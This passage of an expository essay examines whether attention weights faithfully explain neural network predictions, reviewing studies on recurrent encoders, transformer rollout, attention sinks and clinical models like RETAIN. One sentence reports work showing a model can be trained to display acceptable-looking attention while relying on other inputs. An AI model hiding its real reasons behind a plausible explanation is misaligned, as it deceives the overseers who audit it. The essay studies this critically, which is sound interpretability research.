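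Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that a network can be sensitive to its attention weights without having faithful maps. But they also found that the tied networks' vectors retained more information about their own words. Readers who look at shaded words assume that the vectors carry this information. In preliminary tests, adding recurrent layers to ordinary networks had the opposite effect. With three layers, shuffling the weights lowered the score on AG News by only 0.1 points.

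In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) approached the same problem by measuring how similar the vectors at different positions are. They used conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors, which equals 1 if they all point the same way. Across 12 datasets, recurrent encoders had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors pointing in random directions had much lower values, such as 0.08 for the film reviews.

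A cosine of 0.69, the average for the film reviews, corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so these vectors are far from identical. I think the scores at each position are more direct evidence, because two vectors can point in different directions and still favour the same answer. Even so, when Mohankumar and colleagues made the vectors more diverse by training the encoder to reduce conicity, attention agreed better with gradients and the predictions became more sensitive to shuffling. Accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent.

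Another approach is to make attention sparse, so that only a few positions get any weight. Meister, Lazov and colleagues tried this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) and found that it didn't reveal a small set of important words. They measured how evenly the words in a text influence each vector, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence). The recurrent encoder scored 0.71 on film reviews and 0.93 on film-review sentences with ordinary attention, and 0.72 and 0.91 with sparse attention. So even when only three positions get any weight, their vectors can still depend on dozens of words. As attention became sparser, the weights also agreed less with the importance of the words.

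### Removing vectors until the answer changes

Even if the vectors no longer correspond to single words, the weights might still show which *vectors* matter. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this weaker claim independently of Jain and Wallace. They set some of a trained network's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The networks classified questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten possible classes.

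Removing the vector with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. This is some evidence that attention weights show what a model relied on. But in the vast majority of cases, removing the vector with the largest weight didn't change the predicted class, even in networks whose last attention layer typically averaged ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the information that identifies the class is often spread across the text. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic.

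They therefore removed vectors one after another until the predicted class changed. If a ranking puts the important vectors first, this should take few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by gradient, which here measures how much the predicted class's score would rise if a vector's weight increased slightly.

For example, suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.2, 2 and −1, where a positive total means "sport".

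- The total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, so the network answers "sport".
- In the order of the attention weights, the first position goes first. The other weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the total rises to 0.8. Only after the second position has gone too does the total become −1 and the answer change.
- In the order of the gradient, which here is just the score, the second position goes first. The total falls to −0.14, and the answer changes after one removal.

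In 10 of the 16 trained networks with an encoder, removing vectors in gradient order changed the answer with fewer removals than attention order did in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention order did. Serrano and Smith don't claim that the gradient finds the smallest possible set, but this simple method beats the attention ranking so often that the attention ranking can't be a reliable list of what the decision depended on.

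The type of encoder mattered a great deal here too. When a recurrent encoder fed hundreds of word positions into a single attention layer, a surprisingly large share of the vectors had to be removed before the answer changed. With a convolutional encoder, which combines only nearby words, the answer changed after far fewer removals. Networks with no encoder needed fewer still, and in them attention was generally at least as good a guide as the gradient. We would expect this pattern if recurrent encoders copy the evidence to many positions, because removing one vector then leaves plenty of copies.

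Softmax weights are also always positive, so on their own they can't show whether a position counts for or against a prediction. In the example, the third position has a fifth of the attention, but its score counts against "sport". A map would shade it in the same colour as the others. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation must show the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size.

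Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable conclusion about vectors. They grouped vectors from many texts by attention rank, with all the top-ranked vectors in one group, all the second-ranked in the next, and so on. Then they estimated how much information each group carried about the network's output. For recurrent encoders with the kind of attention Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, ranking the groups by this information gave nearly the same order as ranking them by attention weight, with an average tau of 0.92.

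This conflicts with Serrano and Smith less than it seems to. The figure describes averages over a whole dataset and gives extra importance to the top ranks, so individual maps could still be wrong. A vector can also be highly informative but unnecessary if other vectors contain the same information. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't connected the vectors back to the words, and a reader of the map needs that connection.

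### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's results on agreement with other measures but rejected the argument from alternative weights for two main reasons.

First, attention weights aren't free to take any value. A network computes them with parameters that it learned together with the encoder and the last layer, and each part depends on the others. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for every text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. A film review in their data has 179 words on average, so the search could typically adjust about 179 numbers to keep a single output nearly constant, and it isn't surprising that it succeeded.

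Their other objection is that a set of attention weights can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one ("existence does not entail exclusivity"). Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "lifeless", and either word alone would make the prediction negative. Moving attention from one word to the other wouldn't change the prediction, but an attention map that highlights "dull" would still correctly identify a reason for it.

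This reply is good when both maps highlight words that support the answer. It works less well for "waste" and "was", because "was" gives no reason to dislike a film. The alternative map seems to preserve the prediction only because the encoder has mixed the words together, and a reader can't tell from the original map whether this mixing has also affected "waste".

Jain and Wallace had anticipated some of this. They acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations. They thought the model should then highlight all of them, but accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient reason. But someone who wants to know whether removing "dull" would change the prediction also needs to know about "lifeless".

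### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed their own tests. They first retrained each network with equal weights on all positions to find out whether it needed attention. The F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They concluded that the two news tasks couldn't settle the dispute, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped them.

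This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's argument, because 20 Newsgroups was the task with the lowest tau. But tau was also below 0.5 on the diabetes records, where attention clearly helped.

The test also measures whether a network can learn the task without learned attention weights, which is slightly different from whether the network behind a given attention map relied on them. Tutek and Šnajder set the attention weights equal in networks that had already learned to use attention. On 20 Newsgroups this lowered F1 by 9.8 points, compared with 0.8 points when Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the network with equal weights. A network can therefore depend on its attention weights even though another network could do the task almost as well without them.

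Next, they trained eight networks per task with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights varied between them. The weights were fairly stable on film-review sentences, but they varied so much on records of patients without diabetes that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights seemed less surprising there.

### An adversary that has to learn

To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original network's predictions while attending to different positions. Each of these adversaries minimised

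TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b is the original network. The first term, total variation distance, measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. The second, Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention different. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary can't pick convenient weights for each text separately.

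This made it harder to find alternative weights, but adversaries still found them. On film reviews, one adversary's attention diverged from the original by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum, while its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. Its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes records, an adversary could reach a divergence of about 0.41 without losing accuracy, but at 0.646 its F1 score fell to 0.690.

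Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but maintained that Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text had greatly exaggerated the effect. Tutek and Šnajder doubt the test because an adversary has to copy the original network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data. And unless someone knows which words would make a reasonable explanation, they can't tell whether a large divergence means a misleading attention map or another good one.

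Someone could also deliberately use training to hide a model's reasons. Pruthi and colleagues, cited by Meister and colleagues, showed that a model's attention can look acceptable while the model relies on other inputs.

### Giving the weights to a simpler network

In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights identify useful *words*. They trained a small network that processes each word separately, so it can't get information about one word from another word's position. They gave it fixed attention weights from elsewhere instead of letting it learn its own. If the original network's weights pick out informative words, they should help the small network too. The table shows the F1 scores.

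| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself on all four tasks, so the recurrent network's weights can't be arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that those weights measure the importance of words independently of any particular model. The small network performed much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the tasks.

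The comparison is clearest for the film reviews, where the adversary scored 0.905 but a small network using its weights scored only 0.700 with the same setting of λ. The adversary's encoder had probably moved the information to unusual positions, as Meister and colleagues suggest. A result from Wen and colleagues fits this explanation. When they trained adversaries of this kind, the vectors with the largest weights were still the most informative, and tau fell by no more than 0.09. The adversary's weights may therefore describe its own vectors quite well, even though they are a poor guide to the words at those positions.

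The test therefore shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, but not that the original recurrent network's predictions depended on them. A map that a doctor drew by hand might also help the small network, without revealing anything about how the recurrent network works. The test does rule out the idea that ordinary training produces maps as meaningless as the worst ones an adversary can find.

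The anaemia records are an exception to the pattern, because the adversary's weights did as well as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter note that most of these records are positive and that a few words probably indicate the diagnosis, so the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original (a divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere). I don't find this fully convincing, since a divergence of 0.58 is still large. The records average more than 2,000 words, so the adversary may have put its weight on other words that indicate the type of anaemia equally well. If so, both attention maps would be informative, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument allows, but neither would show the unique reason for the diagnosis.

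### Which kind of explanation?

Much of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. If it means a ranking of words by their influence on the output, the tau scores and the removal tests are the relevant evidence. They show that attention over a recurrent encoder ranks words better than chance but unreliably, and that the ranking improves when the encoder mixes less information between words. Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't overturn these results.

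If an explanation has to be the one true account of how the network gets from inputs to outputs, then alternative attention weights that produce the same output are a problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that demanding a unique explanation makes sense under this definition. They also confirmed that misleading alternatives exist for some tasks, and wrote that anyone who looks to attention for such an account should therefore be cautious.

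They also discussed a weaker definition, from Rudin and Riedl, which only requires an explanation to be a plausible reconstruction of the decision. By this definition, an attention map can be an explanation even if other explanations exist. But the experiments with shuffled weights, adversaries and small networks don't show that attention maps are plausible, because people have to judge that, and neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter asked anyone to do so. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) notes that researchers still rarely study the plausibility of attention maps.

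The available evidence suggests that ordinary attention often isn't a very plausible explanation. Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation received 28.6 per cent of the attention in Yelp reviews, though it made up only 11.0 per cent of the text. For paraphrased questions, the figures were 23.0 and 11.6 per cent. As explanations, people preferred attention maps from networks trained to produce more diverse vectors over maps from ordinary networks in 72.3 per cent of the Yelp reviews and 88.4 per cent of the question pairs. But a full stop can be a sensible place for a recurrent network to store a summary of the sentence, so heavy attention on it might be faithful to the vectors even if it looks absurd to a reader.

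*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and notes that most of the original studies covered only classifiers with an encoder. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which presents a system for predicting the laws relevant to a court case, follows Wiegreffe and Pinter in treating attention as a partial explanation. It also checks the attention maps by removing the most heavily weighted sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes. This can show that those sentences matter, but finding out whether others matter more would take a comparison like Serrano and Smith's.

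## What changes when attention is stacked in a transformer?

Most of the networks in those tests had a single attention layer, so there was only one set of weights to display. A transformer has many layers, with several attention heads in each. It starts by turning each token (a word, a piece of a word or an image patch) into a vector. For each token, every head in a layer computes a weighted average over the tokens. The layer adds the heads' combined output to the token's existing vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the layer adds that output too.

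A residual connection carries a token's old vector forward, which lets it pass through the whole network whatever the attention weights are. A map of one layer's attention doesn't show what travels along this path, or what earlier layers have already mixed into each vector.

### Two tokens and two layers

Suppose a transformer with two layers and one head per layer processes two tokens. In layer 1, each token gives half its attention to itself and half to the other token. In layer 2, each token attends only to itself. Token 2's vector already contains information from token 1 when it enters layer 2, so token 1 can still affect token 2's final vector. Someone who looks only at the layer 2 map may conclude otherwise, because token 2 gives no weight to token 1 there.

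Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace this mixing, which they called attention rollout. If V stands for the tokens' vectors and W for a layer's attention weights, they approximate the layer's output as V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, in which each token has a weight of 1 on itself. Halving W + I makes each token's weights sum to 1 again:

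A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout computes A for every layer and multiplies the results. In the example, token 2 has a weight of 0.25 on token 1 and 0.75 on itself in layer 1, and layer 2 doesn't change these weights.

| Map for token 2 | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention in layer 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout over both layers | 0.25 | 0.75 |

To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is singular. They ranked the words by a version of leave-one-out importance that replaces each word with an unknown-word marker instead of deleting it. They compared this ranking with the attention of the token whose final vector the classifier used. The table shows the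 average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

| Layer | Attention weights | Rollout up to that layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The last layer's attention weights, which people might choose to display, were a poor guide to the important words. Rollout was much better, but the first layer's weights did almost as well. This makes sense if mixing is the problem, because each vector still represents a single word when it enters the first layer.

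Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 100 texts from a sentiment task, this time comparing the rankings with gradient-based importance. The correlation was 0.09 for the last layer's weights and 0.13 for rollout. The change of measure can't explain all of this drop, since rollout's correlation with gradients was 0.54 in the small model.

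### What rollout leaves out

Rollout assumes that a layer's attention output and the vector on the residual path count equally. In a real transformer, each head first transforms the vectors, which can make them longer or shorter. If layer 1 in the example shrinks them to a tenth of their length, token 2's new vector is

x₂ + 0.1(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) = 0.05x₁ + 1.05x₂

and only 4.5 per cent of it comes from token 1. If layer 1 makes them ten times as long, the share is 45 per cent. Rollout gives 25 per cent in both cases, because the attention weights are the same.

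The lengths also differ between tokens, which matters even within one head. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT reduced the influence of common words mainly through the length of their transformed vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was (0.06). Without punctuation and special markers, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. A map of the weights therefore leaves out much of the difference in influence between "the" and an unusual noun. In a German-to-English translation model, they also matched words with their translations more accurately when they multiplied each weight by the vector's length.

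Multiplying by length corrects the map of a single head, but it doesn't track information through later layers. The feed-forward networks also make this harder, because they can amplify, suppress or combine whatever a token's vector contains, and rollout skips them.

Abnar and Zuidema also averaged the attention heads in each layer "for simplicity". Suppose one head attends only to token 1 and another only to token 2. The average gives each token half the weight, even if the rest of the network doesn't use the second head's output.

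Rollout also gives the same map whether someone wants "cat" or "dog" explained, because it uses only attention weights and not the last layer, which turns vectors into a prediction. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds gradients and a separate relevance score to the calculation, so that each class gets its own map. It also criticises the original tests of rollout for using no benchmark where the correct relevance is known independently of the network.

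Most chatbots run on transformers in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and this biases rollout towards the start of the text. Suppose there are three tokens, and in every layer each divides its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. After one layer, rollout attributes 0.17 of token 3 to token 1 and the same share to token 2. After two layers, the shares are 0.32 for token 1 and 0.24 for token 2, because some of what token 3 receives from token 2 originally came from token 1. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only models without this restriction, warned that users would have to correct for the bias.

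They described their method as resting on many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that by "influence" it means influence as rollout calculates it, not the exact path information takes through the transformer.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a great deal of attention although they carry little information about the input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them and stresses that a token is a sink only if its attention weight is both large and out of proportion to what the token contributes. In BERT, the sinks are mostly the markers that open a text or separate passages. In today's language models, the first token is usually a sink, and the review cites a finding that it often has the largest weight in 98 per cent of a model's heads.

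The most widely discussed explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. A token with a high score and a very short transformed vector lets the head add almost nothing to the token it is updating. Suppose a sink has a score of 5 and a vector of zero length, and three ordinary words have scores of 0. The sink gets 98 per cent of the attention. Without it, each word would get a third, and the head would add the average of three irrelevant words' vectors. If one of the words is relevant and scores 8, it gets 95 per cent of the attention and the sink gets 5 per cent.

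Kobayashi and colleagues found short vectors for BERT's separator markers, which fits this account. They also mention an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that changing the attention weights on these markers didn't affect BERT's predictions of hidden words.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) compares two language models with 160 million parameters each, trained the same way except that one had a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. Across layers and heads, that model consistently concentrated its attention on the dedicated token and attended less to the other early tokens. To handle long streams of text reliably, it had to keep only that token from the start of the stream in memory, while the ordinary model had to keep several. The position of a sink therefore depends partly on which tokens are available during training, and has little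 to do with what the text says.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found image patches with unusually long vectors, mainly in background areas with little information, and concluded that the network uses these patches for its own internal calculations. This is compatible with the finding that BERT's sinks have short vectors, because Darcet and colleagues measured the vectors that pass from layer to layer, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured what a head adds after transforming them. But "carries little content" can be misleading for images, because a patch that tells us little about its own part of the picture may hold information that the network has stored there.

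Darcet and colleagues added a few empty tokens, called registers, for the network to use instead, and the attention maps became smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get this effect without retraining, by editing the activity of the neurons that create the long vectors. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reassesses the problem across types of vision transformer.

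Researchers still disagree about why sinks form and whether transformers need them. Su and colleagues group the theories into three families: the limits of softmax, circuits that produce extreme values inside the network, and sinks acting as a built-in bias. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax attention can't do certain tasks that depend on a trigger without sinks. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) connects sinks with a second function, preventing oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all the tokens' vectors alike. Layer 1 in the two-token example would make them alike in one step if there were no residual path.

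These accounts could all be partly right. Engineers have been able to check one prediction of the softmax explanation, that sinks should weaken if a head has another way to output almost nothing. Gated attention provides one by multiplying the head's output by a number, computed from the input, that can be close to zero. According to Su and colleagues, gating reduces sinks and improves performance. Even with gating, the weights are not a complete explanation, because a gate near zero can cancel a head's output while its attention map still highlights a relevant word.

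Sinks are especially troublesome for rollout. Suppose a transformer has 12 layers, and in each one every ordinary token gives 98 per cent of its attention to the sink, while the sink attends only to itself. Rollout moves 49 per cent of each token's remaining share to the sink at every layer, so the sink ends up with more than 99.9 per cent. But if the sink's transformed vector is close to zero, each token has kept nearly all its own information, and rollout has wrongly credited almost all of it to the sink.

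### Intervening on attention

None of these corrections guarantees a faithful map, so in some recent studies researchers change a trained model's attention directly and observe the effect on its output.

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) tested a system for detecting fake voices, both synthetic speech and recordings of a real voice played back to a microphone. A pretrained speech transformer processes the sound, and six groups of hand-designed acoustic measurements attend to 13 of its layers. The attention map shows how much each group attends to each layer.

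Won removed the layers from the attention calculation one at a time and measured how much the error rate rose. If the attention map is faithful, removing the layers with the most attention should raise the error rate the most. The rank correlation between a layer's attention and the rise in error rate was 0.62 for replayed recordings. For synthetic speech it was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few layers. Both results come from one model, trained with one random seed.

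The correlation of 0.62 is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 layers. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The p-value was 0.03, so a correlation at least this strong would occur about 3 per cent of the time if there were no relation. That is modest evidence after two such tests. The failure on synthetic speech isn't conclusive either. Won points out that neighbouring layers contain overlapping information, so removing one may do little harm even if the system normally uses it.

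Another of Won's tests supports this contrast. The system also bases its decision on a plain average of the 13 layers, which bypasses attention. When Won switched off the attention output and left only this average, the error rate for replayed recordings rose from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent, but the error rate for synthetic speech fell from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent. The map seems to be informative for replayed recordings, where attention helps the system, but not for synthetic speech, where the system does better without it. A reader could not tell this from the map's appearance, because resampling the recordings left it almost unchanged (an average rank correlation of 0.99).

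*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* describes a similar test on language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The researchers suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of earlier text, so they added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, the average weight on such a token five places back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in one model and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in another. The weights rose by 16 and 24 per cent, but they were small to begin with, so the share of all attention that moved was much smaller.

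The extra attention didn't reliably help. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement. The larger LLaMA model got worse, though the researchers ran it with only two seeds. A fourth model, OPT, improved at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The researchers conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not how much attention they receive. That is plausible, but the intervention was mild, and the researchers confirmed the change in attention weights only at a distance of five tokens. At distances of 40 to 90, where the lack of benefit matters most for their argument, attention sinks may have absorbed the change.

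They also asked whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving a fact from earlier text. They say the answer is no, but their figures don't clearly support this.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | Trials in which the right name beat three others, 80 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | 89.7% | 58.5% |
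| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The models whose attention fell less did better, as we would expect if attention mattered, but three models are too few to establish a link, especially when GPT-2 is about a tenth the size of the others. LLaMA and OPT retrieved facts more often as the distance grew, even though attention fell, which is evidence against a simple link. This evidence is also uncertain, because increasing the distance changed the spacing between the competing facts.

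Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, report a positive result for a model that forecasts measurements such as heart rate and blood chemistry in intensive care. For each forecast, they applied Serrano and Smith's removal method to the three variables with the largest attention weights. The average squared error rose by 0.0417, from an ordinary level of about 0.0023. Removing the three variables with the smallest weights had almost no effect.

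This is good evidence that the heavily weighted variables matter to the model. The other half of the test is less informative, because removing weights close to zero barely changes a weighted average in any network. Unlike Serrano and Smith, Joshi and Hauskrecht didn't compare attention with a random choice of variables or with another ranking, so we don't know whether three other variables would have mattered more.

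The model's design probably helped it pass. The model has a single attention layer with one head, and the vector for each variable contains only that variable's recent history. A weight on bicarbonate therefore applies only to information about bicarbonate, which isn't true in the later layers of a stacked transformer.

The attention map leaves out a path that resembles a residual connection, through which the model adds the last measured value to its attention output. In one case, a patient's last lactate reading was 16.96 and the model forecast 21.33, so attention supplied only the difference of 4.37. The last reading therefore made up about 80 per cent of the forecast, but in the attention map, lactate received only 17 per cent of the attention, less than bicarbonate's 22 per cent.

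### Testing a particular map

The fake-voice detector, with the same parameters, gave different results for two kinds of attack, so a successful test of one model is weak evidence about another. Anyone who offers an attention map to explain predictions needs to test it on the model and kind of data it will be used for. The studies above suggest the following procedure.

1. State what the map is supposed to show. This includes the layer, the heads, any averaging or rollout, and whether the claim is about the original inputs or about the vectors inside the network.
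2. Choose an intervention that matches the claim. To test a claim about words or measurements, change the inputs themselves. Changing the attention weights tests only a claim about vectors. Kadem and Zheng note that setting part of a network to zero can produce activity that never occurs in normal use, and that replacing it with its average value reduces this problem.
3. Check that the intervention changed what it was meant to change, in the same cases and at the same distances where you will measure the output.
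4. Remove the parts that the map ranks highest and record how much the prediction changes. Do the same with equally many random parts, with the lowest-ranked parts, and with the top parts of a rival ranking such as gradient-based importance. A faithful ranking should clearly beat the random choice, and if the rival does more damage, the map has missed something important.
5. Remove overlapping parts together as well as one at a time. If two heads or neighbouring layers do the same job, each will look unimportant while the other remains.
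6. Switch off the whole attention output and see how well the model does without it. If it does just as well, the map can't be the main reason for its predictions.
7. Repeat the test on many inputs and with several random seeds, and report each type of case separately with a margin of error. Run it again whenever someone retrains the model or starts using it on a different kind of data.

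## What goes wrong in clinical risk prediction?

Clinical risk prediction estimates how likely a patient is to develop a disease, return to hospital or die. It is one of Heo and colleagues' two examples of a safety-critical field. Doctors who receive a risk score usually want to know the reason for it, and many models for health records output attention weights as the explanation.

### RETAIN

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, introduced the model that did most to establish this practice. It treats a health record as a series of visits, each with a few codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The patients in their data had 54 visits on average, with about three codes per visit. RETAIN turns such a record into a prediction in five steps:

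1. Each code has its own learned vector, eₖ. The model adds up the vectors of the codes at visit j to get the visit's vector, vⱼ.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each one a score. Softmax converts the scores into visit weights αⱼ, which sum to 1.
3. A second recurrent network computes another set of weights, βⱼ, with one number between −1 and 1 for each entry of vⱼ.
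4. The model multiplies each visit's vector by both kinds of weight and adds up the results: c = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
5. The last layer computes w · c + b, where w and b are learned, and converts the result into a probability.

Choi and colleagues call the βⱼ "variable-level" weights, but an entry of vⱼ isn't a medical variable, since every code at the visit can affect it. To find out what one code added, one has to multiply everything out:

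contribution of code k at visit j = αⱼ × w · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)

This can be far from the visit weights. For example, suppose w is (1.5, 1) and a patient has had two visits.

| Visit | Visit weight | β | Code | Code's vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) | Heart valve disease | (2, 1) | 0.80 |
| Latest | 0.6 | (0.5, −0.8) | Heart valve disease | (2, 1) | 0.42 |
| Latest | 0.6 | (0.5, −0.8) | Blood thinner | (0.5, 2) | −0.74 |

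The latest visit has the larger weight, but its two contributions add up to about −0.32, so it lowers the predicted risk. Choi and colleagues write that the largest αⱼ identifies the visits that contribute to a prediction. In this example, a doctor who relied on the largest αⱼ would pick the wrong visit, whereas the contributions identify the right one.

The contributions have advantages over an ordinary attention map because they can be negative and they add up exactly to the model's score (apart from the constant b). Each one also belongs to a single code at a single visit, because RETAIN doesn't mix the visits before weighting them. This avoids the problem that let attention move from "waste" to "was" in the film review.

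This clarity barely reduced accuracy. Choi and colleagues predicted heart failure from the previous 18 months of records, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who didn't. RETAIN's AUROC was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression, which adds up a fixed coefficient for each code.

However, the formula holds the attention weights fixed, while RETAIN computes them from the whole record. In one of the researchers' own examples, adding two heart drugs to a patient's record reduced the predicted risk from 24.7 to 21.7 per cent. The drugs had negative contributions, but the contributions of heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit also fell, although those codes were still in the record. Reversing the order of the visits in the original record, without changing the codes, reduced the risk from 24.7 to 9.0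 per cent. A code's contribution therefore shows what it added to this particular sum, not how much the risk would change without the code.

Choi and colleagues illustrated RETAIN's interpretability with this one patient. The explanation is plausible because the patient's early skin problems contributed little to the prediction and the later heart problems contributed a lot. They also said the drug example suggests that proper medication can reduce the risk of heart failure, but the model learned only which codes tend to occur together. Patients with a prescription may differ from other patients in many ways, such as how often they see a doctor.

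### Attention over clinical notes

Much of a health record is free text, and networks for text often put attention on top of a recurrent encoder, which mixes the inputs. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) tested such networks on notes averaging about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient. Three tasks used intensive care records: predicting readmission within 30 days, predicting death within a year, and identifying which of 25 conditions a patient had. The other two were predicting readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery.

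The table gives the AUROC of four models, followed by Kendall's tau between the learned attention weights and gradient-based importance. The logistic regression uses only word counts. The fourth model is a recurrent network that takes its attention weights from the logistic regression, so a word with a larger coefficient (positive or negative) gets more attention.

| Task | Logistic regression | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, learned attention | Recurrent, weights from regression | Tau |
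|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Knee surgery | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38–0.49 |
| Hip surgery | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.24–0.33 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

Attention raised these networks' AUROC by between 0.08 and 0.13, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that some tasks don't need attention doesn't apply here. Yet the attention weights agreed only modestly with the gradients. As in Jain and Wallace's earlier tests, agreement was higher (between 0.55 and 0.89) in networks that encode each word on its own.

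Jain and colleagues also searched for different attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged, and found them for most patients. In one case, using different weights changed the predicted probability only from 0.694 to 0.699.

The weights from logistic regression are a more realistic alternative, because nobody chose them separately for each patient to keep the prediction constant. The researchers took trained networks and replaced the learned weights with these. The new weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, but the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 on three tasks and rose slightly on a fourth. On the fifth, identifying the 25 conditions, it fell from 0.86 to 0.81.

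This doesn't show that the original maps were wrong. Both maps might highlight good evidence, such as "respiratory failure" in one and "tracheostomy" in the other, just as "dull" and "lifeless" were both good evidence in the film review. But then either map alone could be incomplete, and neither of Heo and colleagues' two causes explains that.

The logistic regression also came within 0.01 AUROC of the attention network on every task. A hospital that wants an explanation could therefore use the regression and read its coefficients.

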